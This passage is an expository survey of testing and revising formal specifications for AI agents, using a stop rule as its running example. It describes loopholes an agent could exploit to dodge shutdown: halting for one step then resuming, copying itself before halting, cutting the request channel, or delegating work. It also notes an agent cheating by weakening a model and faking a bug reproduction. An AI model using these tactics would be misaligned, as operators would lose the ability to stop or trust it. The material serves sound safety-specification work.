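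The first check passes if even one reachable state contains a request. An agent could obey its first request, wait for the operators to restart it, and then cut the channel, and the check would still pass. To exclude that, the designers need a rule such as AG EF request, which requires that a request remain possible from every reachable state.

### Does it reject broken systems?

Programmers have long tested their tests by inserting faults into a program and counting how many the tests catch. This is *mutation testing*, and it also works on specifications. The tester takes a system that behaves well, breaks it on purpose, and asks the verifier whether the broken version still complies. For the stop rule, the results might look like this:

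| Change to an obedient agent | Does it still satisfy the stop rule? |
|---|---|
| It takes eight steps to halt | No |
| It ignores requests while it is busy with a long task | No |
| It halts for one step and then carries on | Yes |
| It starts a copy of itself and then halts | Yes |
| It cuts the channel for requests | Yes |

The third change exposes a mistake. F≤5 halted requires the agent to be halted in only one state, and nothing in the rule requires it to stay halted. The mistake is easy to overlook until somebody builds an agent that exploits it, because the formula looks like a fair translation of what the operators wanted.

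*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) presents a tool that automatically tests specifications in Dafny, a language in which programmers write specifications alongside their code. These specifications state which inputs the code must handle (preconditions) and what must be true of its output (postconditions). The tool makes small changes to the code, such as replacing a plus with a minus, reversing a comparison or deleting a statement. It produced 118,458 altered versions of 794 programs, and 82% of these, on average, were rejected for violating the specifications.

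A person has to check the survivors, because some changes don't affect what a program does. Amaral and colleagues examined 284 survivors by hand. Of these, 157 were equivalent to the original program, 77 revealed a weak specification, and 50 remained unclear. All 77 came from just five specifications. One of these, for inserting a value into a search tree, required the result to be a valid search tree but did not require it to contain the new value, so code that did nothing would have passed.

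The inspection took one person eight hours. At that rate, inspecting all 11,035 survivors in code with postconditions would have taken about 310 hours. Amaral and colleagues therefore expect developers to use the tool on each new component as they write it.

### Soundness and completeness on examples

Mutation finds specifications that permit too much. A specification can also forbid too much, and Lahiri gives each fault its own measure. A specification is *sound* if it accepts correct behaviour and *complete* if it rejects incorrect behaviour. (Some researchers use the two words the other way round.)

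*Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) showed that a specification can be tested for soundness and completeness using only examples, without a finished program. Each example pairs an input with its correct output. To test soundness, the verifier checks that the specification holds for every pair. To test completeness, a script alters the outputs, and the score is the share of altered outputs that the specification rejects.

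Lahiri's main case is a program that should find the elements two lists have in common. OpenAI's GPT-4 had written this specification for it:

- for every x, if x is in the result, then x is in list *a* and in list *b*;
- no value occurs twice in the result.

Human reviewers had given it their highest label, "strong". In the example, *a* = [3, 4, 5, 6] and *b* = [5, 7, 4, 10], so the correct result is [4, 5].

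| Result | "If … then" | "If and only if" |
|---|---|---|
| [4, 5] | accepted | accepted |
| [6] | rejected | rejected |
| [4] | accepted | rejected |
| [ ] | accepted | rejected |

The first condition keeps wrong elements out of the result but doesn't require the right ones. The empty list passes because it has no elements to check, just as an agent satisfies the stop rule when no requests arrive. Replacing "if … then" with "if and only if" fixes the specification. Since 5 is in both lists, the result must now include it, so [4] fails. The original specification had a completeness score of 0.6.

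Lahiri managed to check 64 of the 153 specifications in the collection. At least three specifications labelled "strong" were too weak. One was for the largest difference between any two numbers in a list. It required only that the answer be at least as large as every difference, so it would accept a million for most lists. In three other tasks, a correct specification failed the soundness test because somebody had copied the examples incorrectly, for instance giving 25 as the cube of 5. A failed test shows that the specification and the example disagree, and a person still has to work out which is wrong.

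A good score also depends on which alterations are used. Lahiri notes that they should resemble real mistakes made by people and AI systems. A specification that rejects random numbers may still accept an answer that is off by one.

### Asking about the cases that separate two candidates

If two different specifications both pass all these tests, a solver can search for a trace that satisfies one and violates the other. If no such trace exists, the specifications are equivalent and the designers can use either. Otherwise, the designers can show the trace to the people who set the requirement and ask whether it is acceptable.

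For the stop rule, the candidate specifications might be "halts within five steps" and "halts within five steps and stays halted until the operators restart it". A run in which the agent halts in time but resumes one step later without being restarted satisfies only the first. The operators can decide whether that run is acceptable without reading either formula.

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, built TiCoder, which uses tests to clarify what a user wants an ordinary program to do. A language model writes many candidate programs and tests, and TiCoder runs every test on every candidate. It first asks the user about the test that divides the candidates most evenly, since either answer then eliminates about half of them. With perfectly even splits, five questions would single out one of 32 candidates.

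In a study of TiCoder, 15 programmers each did three short Python tasks, one under each of three conditions. Each task came with five programs written in advance, one of which was correct. In the first condition, the programmers judged the five programs. In the second, they first said whether each of two tests was right, and TiCoder removed the programs that contradicted their answers. In the third, they had to supply the expected output themselves.

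| | No questions | Right or wrong? | Supply the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct evaluations | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Reported mental load (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% is statistically significant, while the rise to 64% is not. The questions did not make the tasks take longer.

This result is encouraging, but the experiment was small. Each percentage is based on 15 evaluations, and nine of the 15 participants were academics, although Lahiri's 2026 article describes all 15 as professional developers. The researchers also chose tasks for which the model could write sensible tests, and made sure the tests would eliminate some of the wrong programs.

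A single wrong answer from a user eliminates every correct program. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0, so the answer for [1, 2, 4, 6] is 0. Everyone who was shown 0 as the answer approved it, but half of those who had to supply the answer said 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have approved 3 if the system had proposed it. They consider it essential that users can skip questions they are unsure about.

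In a larger simulation, a reference program answered the questions in the user's place. With one version of GPT-4, the top-ranked program was correct on 67% of problems before any questions and on 82% after a single right-or-wrong question. The reference program never makes a mistake, so this is an upper limit on what real users could achieve.

### Specifications written by language models

These tests matter more now that language models write many of the specifications. Paltenghi and Chandra (2026), in *AfterVibe*, cite two studies from 2026 that measured how good such specifications are. One is *Spec-Harness*, which they cite under its earlier title, *VeriAct*. Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) ran two older tools and six language models on 782 short Java methods, using 11 different prompts for the models. The verifier accepted 14,936 of the resulting specifications.

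Acceptance was weak evidence that a specification was good. Of the accepted specifications, 22.7% had no postcondition, so they placed no requirement on the method's output. In another 5.6%, the model had changed the code it was supposed to describe. Misu and colleagues then tested each specification on five correct input-output pairs and on altered versions of the outputs. Only 35.6% accepted at least three quarters of the correct outputs and rejected at least three quarters of the wrong ones.

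One example is a method that swaps upper and lower case and leaves other characters alone. A model wrote a specification for it that the verifier accepted, but the postcondition is too weak. It only requires a lower-case letter to become *some* capital letter, so turning "b" into "Q" would satisfy it. The precondition is too strong because it excludes characters such as "+", which the method handles correctly.

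Acceptance rates can be very misleading, as the results for Houdini, one of the older tools, show. Houdini fills in templates and discards whatever the verifier refutes. It had the highest acceptance rates in the study, 94% on one collection of methods and 67% on the other. But the verifier never refutes a precondition, so Houdini kept contradictory ones. In 90.7% of its accepted specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition ruled out every valid input, so the postcondition never applied and the specification passed only vacuously.

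Newer models do better, but they still write specifications that are accepted without being adequate. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-6.1 Sol, produced accepted specifications for 88% of the tasks in one collection and adequate ones for 60%. On a sample from the other collection, the figures were 74% and 25%. When the agent could also see separate scores for accepting correct cases and rejecting incorrect ones, the adequate shares rose to 75% and 41%, measured on examples it had not seen. The measure of adequacy is rough, and matched the judgement of two human raters for 67 of 100 specifications. The models were also given the code, so they only had to describe what it did, not what somebody wanted it to do.

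The other study, *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026), tests that harder skill by giving models 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, and asking for formal specifications of valid inputs and correct outputs. The researchers ran each specification on the site's official tests and on "hacks", which are inputs that competitors devise to break each other's programs. A specification passed only if it gave the right verdict on every case. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 77.8% of the problems and two other leading models of early 2026 on 51.1% and 57.8%, though stronger models have since appeared. Open models passed on at most 25.5%.

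Models often failed to specify problems they could solve. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had specified incorrectly and in which every input has a single correct output. The model wrote a correct program for 153 of them. Many of the faulty specifications were too permissive. If the tests had checked only whether specifications accept correct cases, the model's success rate would have been 77% instead of 58%.

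Asking a language model to review the specifications was not a reliable substitute for running them. When GPT-5.3 Codex judged its own work, it approved 49 of 191 specifications that a concrete test case had shown to be wrong.

Testing each requirement separately seems to help. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* describes a system that splits a description into single requirements and writes tests for each, so that a failed test shows which clause needs repair. With Claude Opus 4.5, the system succeeded on 86.6% of the specification tasks in the VERINA benchmark.

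Paltenghi and Chandra test specifications by giving them to a second AI agent that has seen neither the original program nor the conversation that produced it. If the agent can rebuild an equivalent program, the specification includes what matters. In one case, a developer summarized a change without mentioning that a failed read and a failed deletion need different error codes. The program rebuilt from that summary used the same code for both and scored 0.5 out of 6, while one rebuilt from a fuller specification scored 6. Across 72 projects, model-extracted specifications averaged 5.06.

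These specifications were in prose, and language models did part of the grading. The second agent could also fill gaps using the surrounding code and its assumptions about what programmers usually want. A synthesis tool follows the specification literally, which is how it produced the maze robot that parks in the other robot's corner. This makes it a tougher test of a safety specification.

### Why the Riemann proof was easier to trust

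People only had to validate the statement of the Riemann hypothesis, however long its Lean proof is. The statement fits in a sentence: every zero of the zeta function, apart from the "trivial" ones at the negative even numbers, has real part 1/2. Mathematicians have long agreed on what these terms mean, and they could also test the formal definition of the zeta function against known facts. Lean's library contains a proof that its zeta function equals π²/6 at 2, as Euler found in the eighteenth century, and a faulty definition would probably have failed that test.

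The safety specification G ¬harm, which means that nobody ever comes to harm, is even shorter than that statement, but all the difficulty is in defining its one predicate. The two causal definitions of harm give different figures for the same pair of medical treatments, and there is no established value, such as π²/6, to compare them with. Even if a verifier proved that an agent satisfied either version, experts would still disagree about whether the agent is harmless.

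### Which tests work for notions such as harm?

Consistency, realisability and vacuity checks work regardless of what the predicates mean, because they only examine how the formula relates to the models. They can reveal unexpected problems. For example, if an agent has one ambulance and two emergencies, and leaving a patient without help counts as harm, then G ¬harm is unrealisable. But these checks can't determine whether leaving the second patient without help *should* count as harm.

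Testing a specification on examples requires somebody to supply the right answers. That is fairly easy for a term like "halted", since engineers can observe whether a program is still running and agree on most cases. On Codeforces, an official checker determines whether an output is correct. Nobody has such a checker for harm, and people disagree about cases such as a car that injures its driver to avoid a worse crash. Examples can still serve as tests where nearly everyone agrees. Disputed cases require a policy decision, and a single score for soundness or completeness would hide that.

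Mutation is also harder to automate. A tool can reverse a comparison in a program without understanding it, but people have to think of the ways an agent might harm someone, so the list covers only the dangers they have thought of. Rewarding outsiders for finding harmful behaviour that the definition permits would lengthen the list, much as hacks on Codeforces add cases that the official tests miss.

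Looking for cases on which two candidate specifications disagree is probably the testing method that carries over best to AI safety. Philosophers and computer scientists invented the stories of the stolen golf clubs and the two sharpshooters by hand, and these showed where the two causal definitions of harm disagree. A program could search for such cases systematically by going through all small structural causal models and listing those on which the definitions differ. This is feasible because a yes-or-no variable that depends on two other yes-or-no variables has only 16 possible equations. People would then judge short stories based on the listed models instead of judging formulas.

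The TiCoder study suggests that designers should be careful how they ask people to judge harm. If people tend to approve whatever answer they see, they may approve a wrong verdict about harm, and no later calculation will expose the mistake as it would expose a missing number. One precaution would be to show half of the judges the opposite verdict. If the two halves then give different answers, the designers will learn how suggestible the judges are, but they still won't know what counts as harm.

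## How can a specification be changed without losing established guarantees?

By the time a test exposes a fault in a specification, proofs, monitors and other systems may already rely on it. If every correction meant redoing all that work, people would put corrections off. Much of the work usually remains valid, and which parts do depends on whether the change strengthens or weakens the specification.

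### Which proofs survive a change

A proof of compliance shows that every trace the agent can produce in its assumed environment belongs to the set of acceptable traces. Weakening a requirement enlarges that set, so it still contains all the agent's traces and the proof still holds. Strengthening a requirement shrinks the set and may exclude a trace the agent can produce, so someone has to run the verifier again.

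The reverse is true of assumptions about the environment. Weakening an assumption lets the environment do more, so the agent may meet situations the proof never covered. Strengthening an assumption only removes situations, so the proof still covers those that remain.

Suppose engineers have proved the stop rule, G (request → F≤5 halted), on the assumption that requests arrive at least 20 steps apart:

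| Change | Kind of change | Existing proof |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may take ten steps to halt | Weaker requirement | Holds |
| The agent must halt within three steps | Stronger requirement | Reopened |
| The agent must also stay halted until a restart | Stronger requirement | Holds for the old part only |
| A smoke alarm must also make the agent halt | Stronger requirement | Holds for requests, not for alarms |
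| Requests may arrive at any time | Weaker assumption | Reopened |
| Requests arrive only in office hours | Stronger assumption | Holds, but covers nothing at night |

A reopened proof may still succeed. For example, if the agent always halts within two steps, the verifier will also confirm the three-step rule. The change in the last row is more worrying. Adding an assumption never invalidates a proof of this kind, so it is tempting to add one when a proof fails. But under the assumption in that row, the agent could ignore every request at night and still comply.

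This pattern has exceptions. A weaker requirement can break the proofs of other systems that use it as a premise. Suppose a safety door unlocks six steps after a stop request, because the robot behind it will have halted by then. If the designers then allow the robot ten steps to halt, the robot's proof still holds, but the door may open onto a moving robot. The pattern applies only to requirements that restrict every run. The formula `AG EF request` instead requires that some continuation contain a request, and a stronger assumption might rule out that continuation.

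### What to give up when requirements conflict

In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a theory of how to change a set of beliefs rationally, now known as AGM. The theory grew partly out of earlier work by Alchourrón and Makinson on changes in legal codes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), AGM represents beliefs as a set K of sentences that includes all its logical consequences, and defines three operations on it. *Expansion*, K + p, adds the sentence p. *Contraction*, K ÷ p, removes p along with enough other sentences that p no longer follows. *Revision*, K * p, adds p and removes whatever contradicts it. Revision can be done by contracting by ¬p and then expanding by p: K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p.

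A rational revision has to satisfy six basic postulates:

- *Closure:* the result includes all its own consequences.
- *Success:* the result includes p.
- *Inclusion:* the result includes nothing that does not follow from K and p together.
- *Vacuity:* if p does not contradict K, revision simply adds p.
- *Consistency:* the result is consistent, provided p itself is.
- *Extensionality:* logically equivalent inputs give the same result.

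The postulates are based on the principle of minimal change, which is to give up beliefs only when forced to, and then as few as possible. The surgical robot from earlier must halt within five steps of every request and must never halt during an operation. Suppose the hospital learns that surgeons sometimes send a request and keep operating for more than five steps. Revision has to accept this fact, so one of the two rules has to go, but the postulates don't determine which. AGM chooses using a ranking called *entrenchment*, giving up the least entrenched sentences first. For a specification, people have to supply the ranking by deciding which rule matters more.

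Minimal change also affects how much of the rejected rule is kept. K contains the weaker statement "the robot halts within five steps of a request if no operation is under way", because the original rule implies it. A careful revision can keep this statement, since it is compatible with the new fact. But if the specification is only a list of rules and people revise it by deleting whole items, deleting the original rule also removes the weaker statement. Anyone who deletes a rule should therefore first look for a weaker version worth keeping.

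Keeping every consequence can preserve too much. AGM's postulate of *Recovery* requires that removing p and then adding it back restore everything in K. Suppose someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, discovers that the book is a novel, and stops believing that she had a child. If a reliable source then reports that she did have a child, Recovery requires the reader to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter. Such results make Recovery the most disputed postulate in the field. It does not hold when people revise a plain list of beliefs, which logicians call a *belief base*.

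Two lists of statements with the same consequences can still give different results when revised in the same way. Suppose Abe believes that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal, will vote for it. Bob believes that the party will support it and that Ms Smith will vote for it if and only if the party does. They agree on everything until both learn that the party is opposed. Abe still expects her to vote for the subsidy, while Bob now expects her not to. Specification writers can avoid such unexpected results by recording the reason for each rule. For example, "five steps, because the door opens after six" is more useful to a later editor than "five steps" alone.

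The most contested postulate for revision is Success, which requires accepting every input, because some inputs are not worth accepting. In 1997, Makinson proposed *screened revision*, which marks certain beliefs as a core. It rejects any input that contradicts the core and never removes a core belief when accepting other inputs.

### Correcting an error or recording a change

AGM assumes that the world stays the same while people learn more about it. *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (Katsuno and Mendelzon, 1992) argues that recording a change in the world, called *update*, needs substantially different postulates.

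Suppose operators know that exactly one of an agent's two stop channels works, but not which. If a test shows that channel A works, they can conclude that channel B is broken. If a technician instead repairs channel A, B may work too, since A may have been the broken one. Vacuity requires the operators to add "A works" to what they knew in both cases, because the two are consistent. They would then conclude that B is broken, which is justified after the test but not after the repair.

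Whether a revision corrects a mistake or follows a change in the world determines which older conclusions remain trustworthy. Suppose a specification assumes that an agent halts in five steps, but a monitor finds that it takes eight. If it always took eight, every conclusion that relied on the five-step assumption is suspect, and someone should review past incidents involving the safety door. If an upgrade slowed the agent last Monday, conclusions about earlier runs still stand. A specification's version history should therefore record the reason for each revision.

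### Repairing a specification that no system can satisfy

Software can propose repairs for an unrealisable specification, usually by adding assumptions about the environment. *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) describes a procedure for GR(1), a fragment of temporal logic that separates assumptions from guarantees and allows fast checks:

1. The program computes a *counterstrategy*, a plan by which the environment can force a violation.
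2. It generates candidate assumptions that each rule out this plan.
3. The user or the program picks one and adds it to the specification.
4. If the specification is still unrealisable, the procedure starts again.

For the surgical robot, the counterstrategy is to send a request and keep operating for the next five steps. Any of these assumptions would rule it out:

- No request ever arrives.
- No request arrives during an operation.
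- Whenever a request arrives, the surgeons are not operating in at least one state from then until five steps later.

Each assumption is weaker than the one before it, and each makes the specification realisable. Under the first, the robot satisfies the stop rule vacuously, but under the last, it can wait for the surgeons to pause and then halt. Repair tools should therefore prefer weak assumptions. *Interpolation-Based GR(1) Assumptions Refinement* (Cavezza and Alrajeh, 2016) presents a method that targets the part of the specification that causes the conflict and finds weaker assumptions than the methods it was compared with. *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications* (2019) adds an algorithm that removes redundant assumptions.

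None of these tools can check whether surgeons will pause. Adding the assumption that they will makes the surgeons responsible for avoiding the conflict. The designers could instead weaken the guarantee, so that during an operation the robot halts only once the operation is over. The surgeons could then work as before but would have to wait longer for the robot to stop. The hospital has to choose between adding the assumption and weakening the guarantee.

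### An untrusted proposer and a symbolic governor

Repair tools work on a specification before a system runs, while Lanotte (2026), in *Protected Cores Are Not Enough*, considers revision during operation. Suppose a hospital requires that at least 90% of low-oxygen alarms lead to a documented intervention between one and three time units later. If new staffing or sensors cause persistent violations, an AI system, the *proposer*, suggests a revised rule, and separate software, the *governor*, decides whether to adopt it. The proposer can be any kind of model, and the guarantees do not depend on its being competent or honest.

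Designers divide both halves of the rule into a protected part and an adaptable part:

trigger = protected trigger OR adaptable trigger

response = protected response AND adaptable response

No revision may change the protected parts of the specification, which form the *protected core*. The designers also fix an envelope of permitted success rates and time windows. In the hospital, they might protect the critical alarms and the requirement that an intervention take place. The proposer could then add or drop other alarms, or also require a signature. But no number of revisions can exempt a critical alarm or count a case without an intervention as a success. This is logically certain, since A implies "A or B", and "A and B" implies A.

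A revision takes effect in four stages:

1. The monitor detects a drop in the success rate, and the proposer suggests candidates.
2. The governor discards any candidate that changes the core, changes both adaptable parts at once or leaves the envelope. It selects at most one of the others.
3. The old rule stays in force while the governor records how the candidate would have done on new cases.
4. Once the evidence is strong enough, the candidate replaces the old rule from the next event onwards.

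Only cases that arise after a candidate is selected count as evidence about it. A proposer that picks the best of many candidates on past data will tend to pick one that was lucky on that data, so the same data would overstate how well it performs.

Some alarms will still be pending when the rule changes. The governor applies to each obligation the version of the rule that was in force when the obligation arose. In Lanotte's test case, an alarm went off under a rule that allowed eight time units, and the intervention came after six. If a three-unit rule had been applied retroactively, this timely response would have counted as a failure. The principle also prevents anyone from excusing a late response by extending the deadline while the alarm is pending.

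### Failures that an average hides

The protected core guarantees that the rule still *covers* critical alarms, but not that anyone responds to them. Suppose 95% of alarms are routine and staff respond to 99% of these in time, while the other 5% are critical and staff respond to only 40%. The overall success rate is

0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.9405 + 0.02 ≈ 96%

which is comfortably above a threshold of 90%. Even if staff missed every critical alarm, the total would still be 94%. Lanotte calls this a *masked core failure*. The governor prevents it by testing the protected cases separately, against a threshold of their own.

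For both groups, the governor computes a cautious lower bound on the success rate:

L = p̂ − √( ln(π²q² / 6δ) / 2q )

Here p̂ is the observed success rate in q completed cases, and δ is the acceptable probability of error. The candidate passes when both bounds reach their thresholds. Because the governor checks after every case, an inadequate candidate has many chances to pass by luck. The formula therefore limits the error probability for the check after q cases to 6δ/(π²q²), and these limits add up to at most δ however many checks are made.

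A *lifetime error budget* limits the total risk of error across successive revisions. With a budget of 5%, the first revision might get 2.5%, the next 1.25%, and so on, so the total never exceeds 5%. Lanotte proves that the budget limits the probability of ever adopting a revision whose test cases had, on average, too low an underlying chance of success.

This protection requires a lot of data. If the first revision splits its 2.5% equally between the two groups, the governor needs 928 critical alarms to confirm a rate of 90%, even if staff respond to every one. If one alarm in 100 is critical, that takes about 92,800 alarms in total. The lifetime budget adds little to this, since by the formula the tenth revision would need about 1,270 critical alarms.

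### What the experiments found

Lanotte tested the governor in simulations with a small machine-learning model as the proposer. The model was never given the success rate on protected cases, so it proposed revisions with masked failures even though no one had designed it to do so.

One experiment compared a conventional test, repeated as the data came in, with Lanotte's more cautious bound. When the candidate's true success rate was 89.9%, just short of the required 90%, the conventional test wrongly accepted it in 190 of 1,000 runs, while Lanotte's bound never did. When the true rate was 98%, both accepted it every time, but the conventional test needed a median of 54 cases and Lanotte's bound needed 1,461.

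In another experiment, every response to a protected case failed. When protected cases made up 1%, 3% or 5% of all cases, a governor that checked only the overall success rate adopted the revision in all 200 runs, while one that also checked the protected cases never adopted it. The stricter governor also failed to adopt some good revisions. When the success rate on protected cases was 92%, above the required 90%, it had not adopted the revision in any of 100 runs by the end of the simulation.

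A longer simulation allowed repeated revisions while conditions for protected cases worsened. The governor that checked only the overall rate made an average of 4.82 revisions per run. In 27 of 100 runs, it adopted at least one revision while the protected success rate was below the threshold. The stricter governor averaged 2.68 revisions per run and never adopted one while the protected rate was below the threshold.

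The hospital case used 30,000 simulated alarms, with made-up response rates. The proposer suggested extending the window from three time units to eight. The overall success rate was then 95.3%, but the rate for critical alarms was only 60.8%. A check of the overall rate would have admitted the change after 3,321 cases, but the stricter governor refused it throughout. The governor rejected another proposal, which dropped the intervention requirement, before collecting any data.

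All these guarantees cover only the cases the governor used for testing. Two wards could produce identical records up to adoption and then diverge because one loses half its nurses the next day. The conclusion that the new rule will continue to work assumes that conditions will stay stable, and Lanotte stresses that no finite record can establish that they will. The governor also allows only one candidate per version, so a candidate that never passes can block further revision indefinitely.

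### Agents that revise their own invariants

Lanotte's governor needs designers who can say in advance what to protect. For existing software, often nobody has written down what must always be true (the program's invariants). *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which AI agents read a program's code, documentation and bug reports, then write a model of the program and a list of its invariants in the specification language TLA+. The agents correct the invariants as they learn more.

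Different mistakes in a model need different checks. The agents record real runs of the program and test whether the model allows them. If it doesn't, an agent repairs the model, but it can cheat by making the model allow anything. A model checker therefore also searches the repaired model for states that violate an invariant. For example, one agent was modeling Kudu, a database that keeps copies of a log on several servers. It repaired its model by letting a server overwrite the end of its log unconditionally. The model then allowed the recorded runs, but the model checker found that a delayed message could erase an entry that the servers had already committed.

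When the model violates an invariant, the model may be wrong, the program may have a bug, or the invariant may be wrong. The agents try to reproduce the violation in the running program to separate real bugs from faults in the model. They may change an invariant only if they can cite strong evidence from the code or its history that the invariant was mistaken. For example, one textbook invariant requires a database to store an entry on disk before reporting it as committed. MongoDB's revision history showed that its developers had deliberately given up this guarantee for speed, so the agents used a weaker invariant for MongoDB.

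Cheng and colleagues applied Specula to 48 systems and found 249 bugs, 207 of them new. They had reported 89 to the developers, who had confirmed 68. On five of the systems, Specula found 62 bugs, while the same language model with standard TLA+ tools found three. The agents revised invariants in 36 systems and repaired the model in all 48.

The hardest invariant to get right required that two gateways on a network link never both be on standby. The model checker kept finding legitimate exceptions, such as a handover from one gateway to the other, and the agents needed four revisions to reach a version that Cheng and colleagues consider correct. From outside, these revisions look much like monster-barring, the habit of excluding each awkward case as it comes up. The difference is that the agents are instructed to cite evidence, but they can disobey that instruction. A weaker language model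 broke a similar one in six of 39 false alarms, when it "reproduced" the bug by inserting an illegal state into the running program.

Specula has no protected core. This is reasonable for finding bugs, because every reported bug comes with a test that reproduces it, so a wrong invariant alone cannot produce a false report. But if the agents weaken an invariant too far, it can hide a bug, and the results don't show how often this happened. The agents also drew 87% of their invariants at least partly from the code and its comments, so they may sometimes have mistaken a programmer's error for the intended behaviour.

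### Keeping track of what depends on what

The safety door became dangerous because nobody had connected it to the robot's five-step limit. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a *living assurance specification* for machines such as self-driving cars and drones. This specification would hold a system's requirements, assumptions and component contracts in a form that software can process, and link each requirement to its source, tests, proofs and the monitors that enforce it. A *continuous assurance case* would link every safety claim to its evidence and to the assumptions under which that evidence is valid.

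After a change, engineers could follow these links to find what they need to recheck. If they replace a camera's image classifier and the new one meets the same contract, they need to recheck only the classifier. If they change what the classifier reports to the planner, several later claims may no longer hold. New weather conditions might invalidate the tests used to set a monitor's alarm threshold, even if the car is still safe. In the door example, engineers could have used a link from the door's proof to the five-step rule to see that the proof needed rechecking as soon as someone changed the rule to ten.

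Zheng and colleagues offer this as a research agenda, not a working system, and note that the rules for deciding which evidence remains valid after a change still need developing. Links will also be missing wherever people or tools fail to record them.

### Revisions that remove violations by permitting them

The easiest way to eliminate violations is to weaken the rule. Lanotte warns that a learning system allowed to freely rewrite its own specification may do this. Persistent violations can mean that the rule is out of date or that the system has become less safe, and a monitor cannot distinguish between the two. For example, nurses may start arriving late because the ward has a new layout or because it is short of staff.

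Statistical testing does not solve this problem, because it measures whether a rule is being met, and weaker rules are easier to meet. The governor rejected the eight-unit window only because staff missed about 40% of critical alarms even with the extra time. If they had met the longer deadline 99% of the time, it would have accepted the change. The test did not measure whether a patient short of oxygen can wait eight units. The designers decided that medical question when they included eight units in the envelope, so the protection depends on how well they chose the limits.

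Without fixed limits, a series of small changes can add up to one that nobody would have approved at once. If each revision lengthens the stop rule's deadline by a fifth, a deadline of five steps grows to about 31 after ten revisions. Reviewers should compare a new version with the original as well as with its predecessor, and examine runs that only the new version permits. They can also keep the old monitor running after a change and publish both counts of violations, so that readers can see whether an apparent improvement comes only from the new wording.

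A ban on all weakening would be too strict. MongoDB's developers had a reason to give up their stronger guarantee, and the surgical robot's two rules cannot both be kept if surgeons may operate as they like. Such a ban would also be easy to evade unless it covered added assumptions, such as the assumption that requests arrive only in office hours.

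## What happens to a specification when its concepts change?

Engineers can tighten or relax the stop rule as long as it is clear which states count as *halted*. Replacing the world model can make this unclear, because the new model may divide the world into different states. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent that must keep a region of space at a particular temperature. Its programmers gave it a model based on classical physics and defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model that does not contain atoms as basic objects, the definition of its goal may no longer refer to anything. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*, where an agent's *ontology* is the set of states or objects that its model uses to describe the world.

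Programmers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which do not depend on the model. De Blanc objects that these are only a proxy for the changes in the world that programmers care about, and that the agent may manipulate the readings.

### Translating a goal into a new model

De Blanc's method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state with some probability, and that state produces a sensor reading. A map φ turns each state s of the new model into a probability distribution over the states t of the old one. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states it corresponds to:

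U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) · U_old(t)

A program finds φ by also looking for a map in the opposite direction and adjusting both maps until each model can stand in for the other. For each action, it translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts the result there, translates that result back, and compares it with the new model's prediction. It does the same in reverse, and makes similar comparisons for the sensor readings. The best pair of maps is the one with the smallest total error, which doesn't depend on what the states are named.

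De Blanc tried this on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent's original model of the corridor has four positions, and its revised model has five. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the old model with the same end of the new one and split the new model's middle position about evenly between the old model's two middle positions. The agent's goal was still the right end.

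The result can be less clear when the new model divides an old state in two. Suppose the old model has only the states *running* and *halted*, and the agent then learns to hand its work to other programs. The new model has three states: *running*, *off*, and *delegated*, in which the agent's own program has stopped but the other programs continue its work.

| New state | First mapping | Second mapping |
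|---|---|---|
| Running | running | running |
| Delegated | halted | running |
| Off | halted | halted |

A stop request arrives, and two steps later the agent is in the *delegated* state and stays there. The agent obeys the stop rule under the first mapping but breaks it under the second.

The sensor part of de Blanc's criterion would match *delegated* to either *halted* or *running*, depending on which sensor the agent has. If the sensor is a light that shows whether the agent's own program is active, *delegated* looks like *halted*. If it is a meter for all the computing power in use, *delegated* looks like *running*. Neither match reflects why the operators wanted the agent to stop. The method carries over what the old model predicted, and people have to check whether it also carries over what they wanted. De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models.

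A more recent definition has a similar gap. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines an ontology translation as a linear map that turns one ontology's descriptions into the other's. Checking that a map qualifies requires knowing how the old ontology describes each case, but whether the old ontology would describe a case as *delegated* is the question in dispute.

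### Concepts that different minds might share

Translation would be easier if every good model contained the important concepts. John Wentworth calls this possibility the natural abstraction hypothesis. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview, he divides it into three claims: that many different minds will arrive at roughly the same abstractions, that these are mostly the ones people use, and that they consist of the information about each part of the world that remains relevant far away.

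One of his arguments is that babies learn what "apple" means from one or two examples. There are so many ways to sort images into apples and non-apples that learning the right one by brute force would take an astronomical number of examples. Babies must therefore already have some idea of which groupings are likely to have a name.

If the hypothesis is true, specification writers could refer to trees and windows without defining them in terms of physics, and could expect a capable AI system to have the same concepts. They could also look for those concepts inside a neural network and attach the specification's predicates to them.

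Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when such a translation is certain to exist. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Alice's variable Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation:* for anyone who knows Λ, learning X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- *Redundancy:* X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

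The temperature of a gas at equilibrium roughly meets both conditions. It can be determined from any sizeable portion of the gas, and once it is known, the details of one portion are almost no help in predicting those of a distant one.

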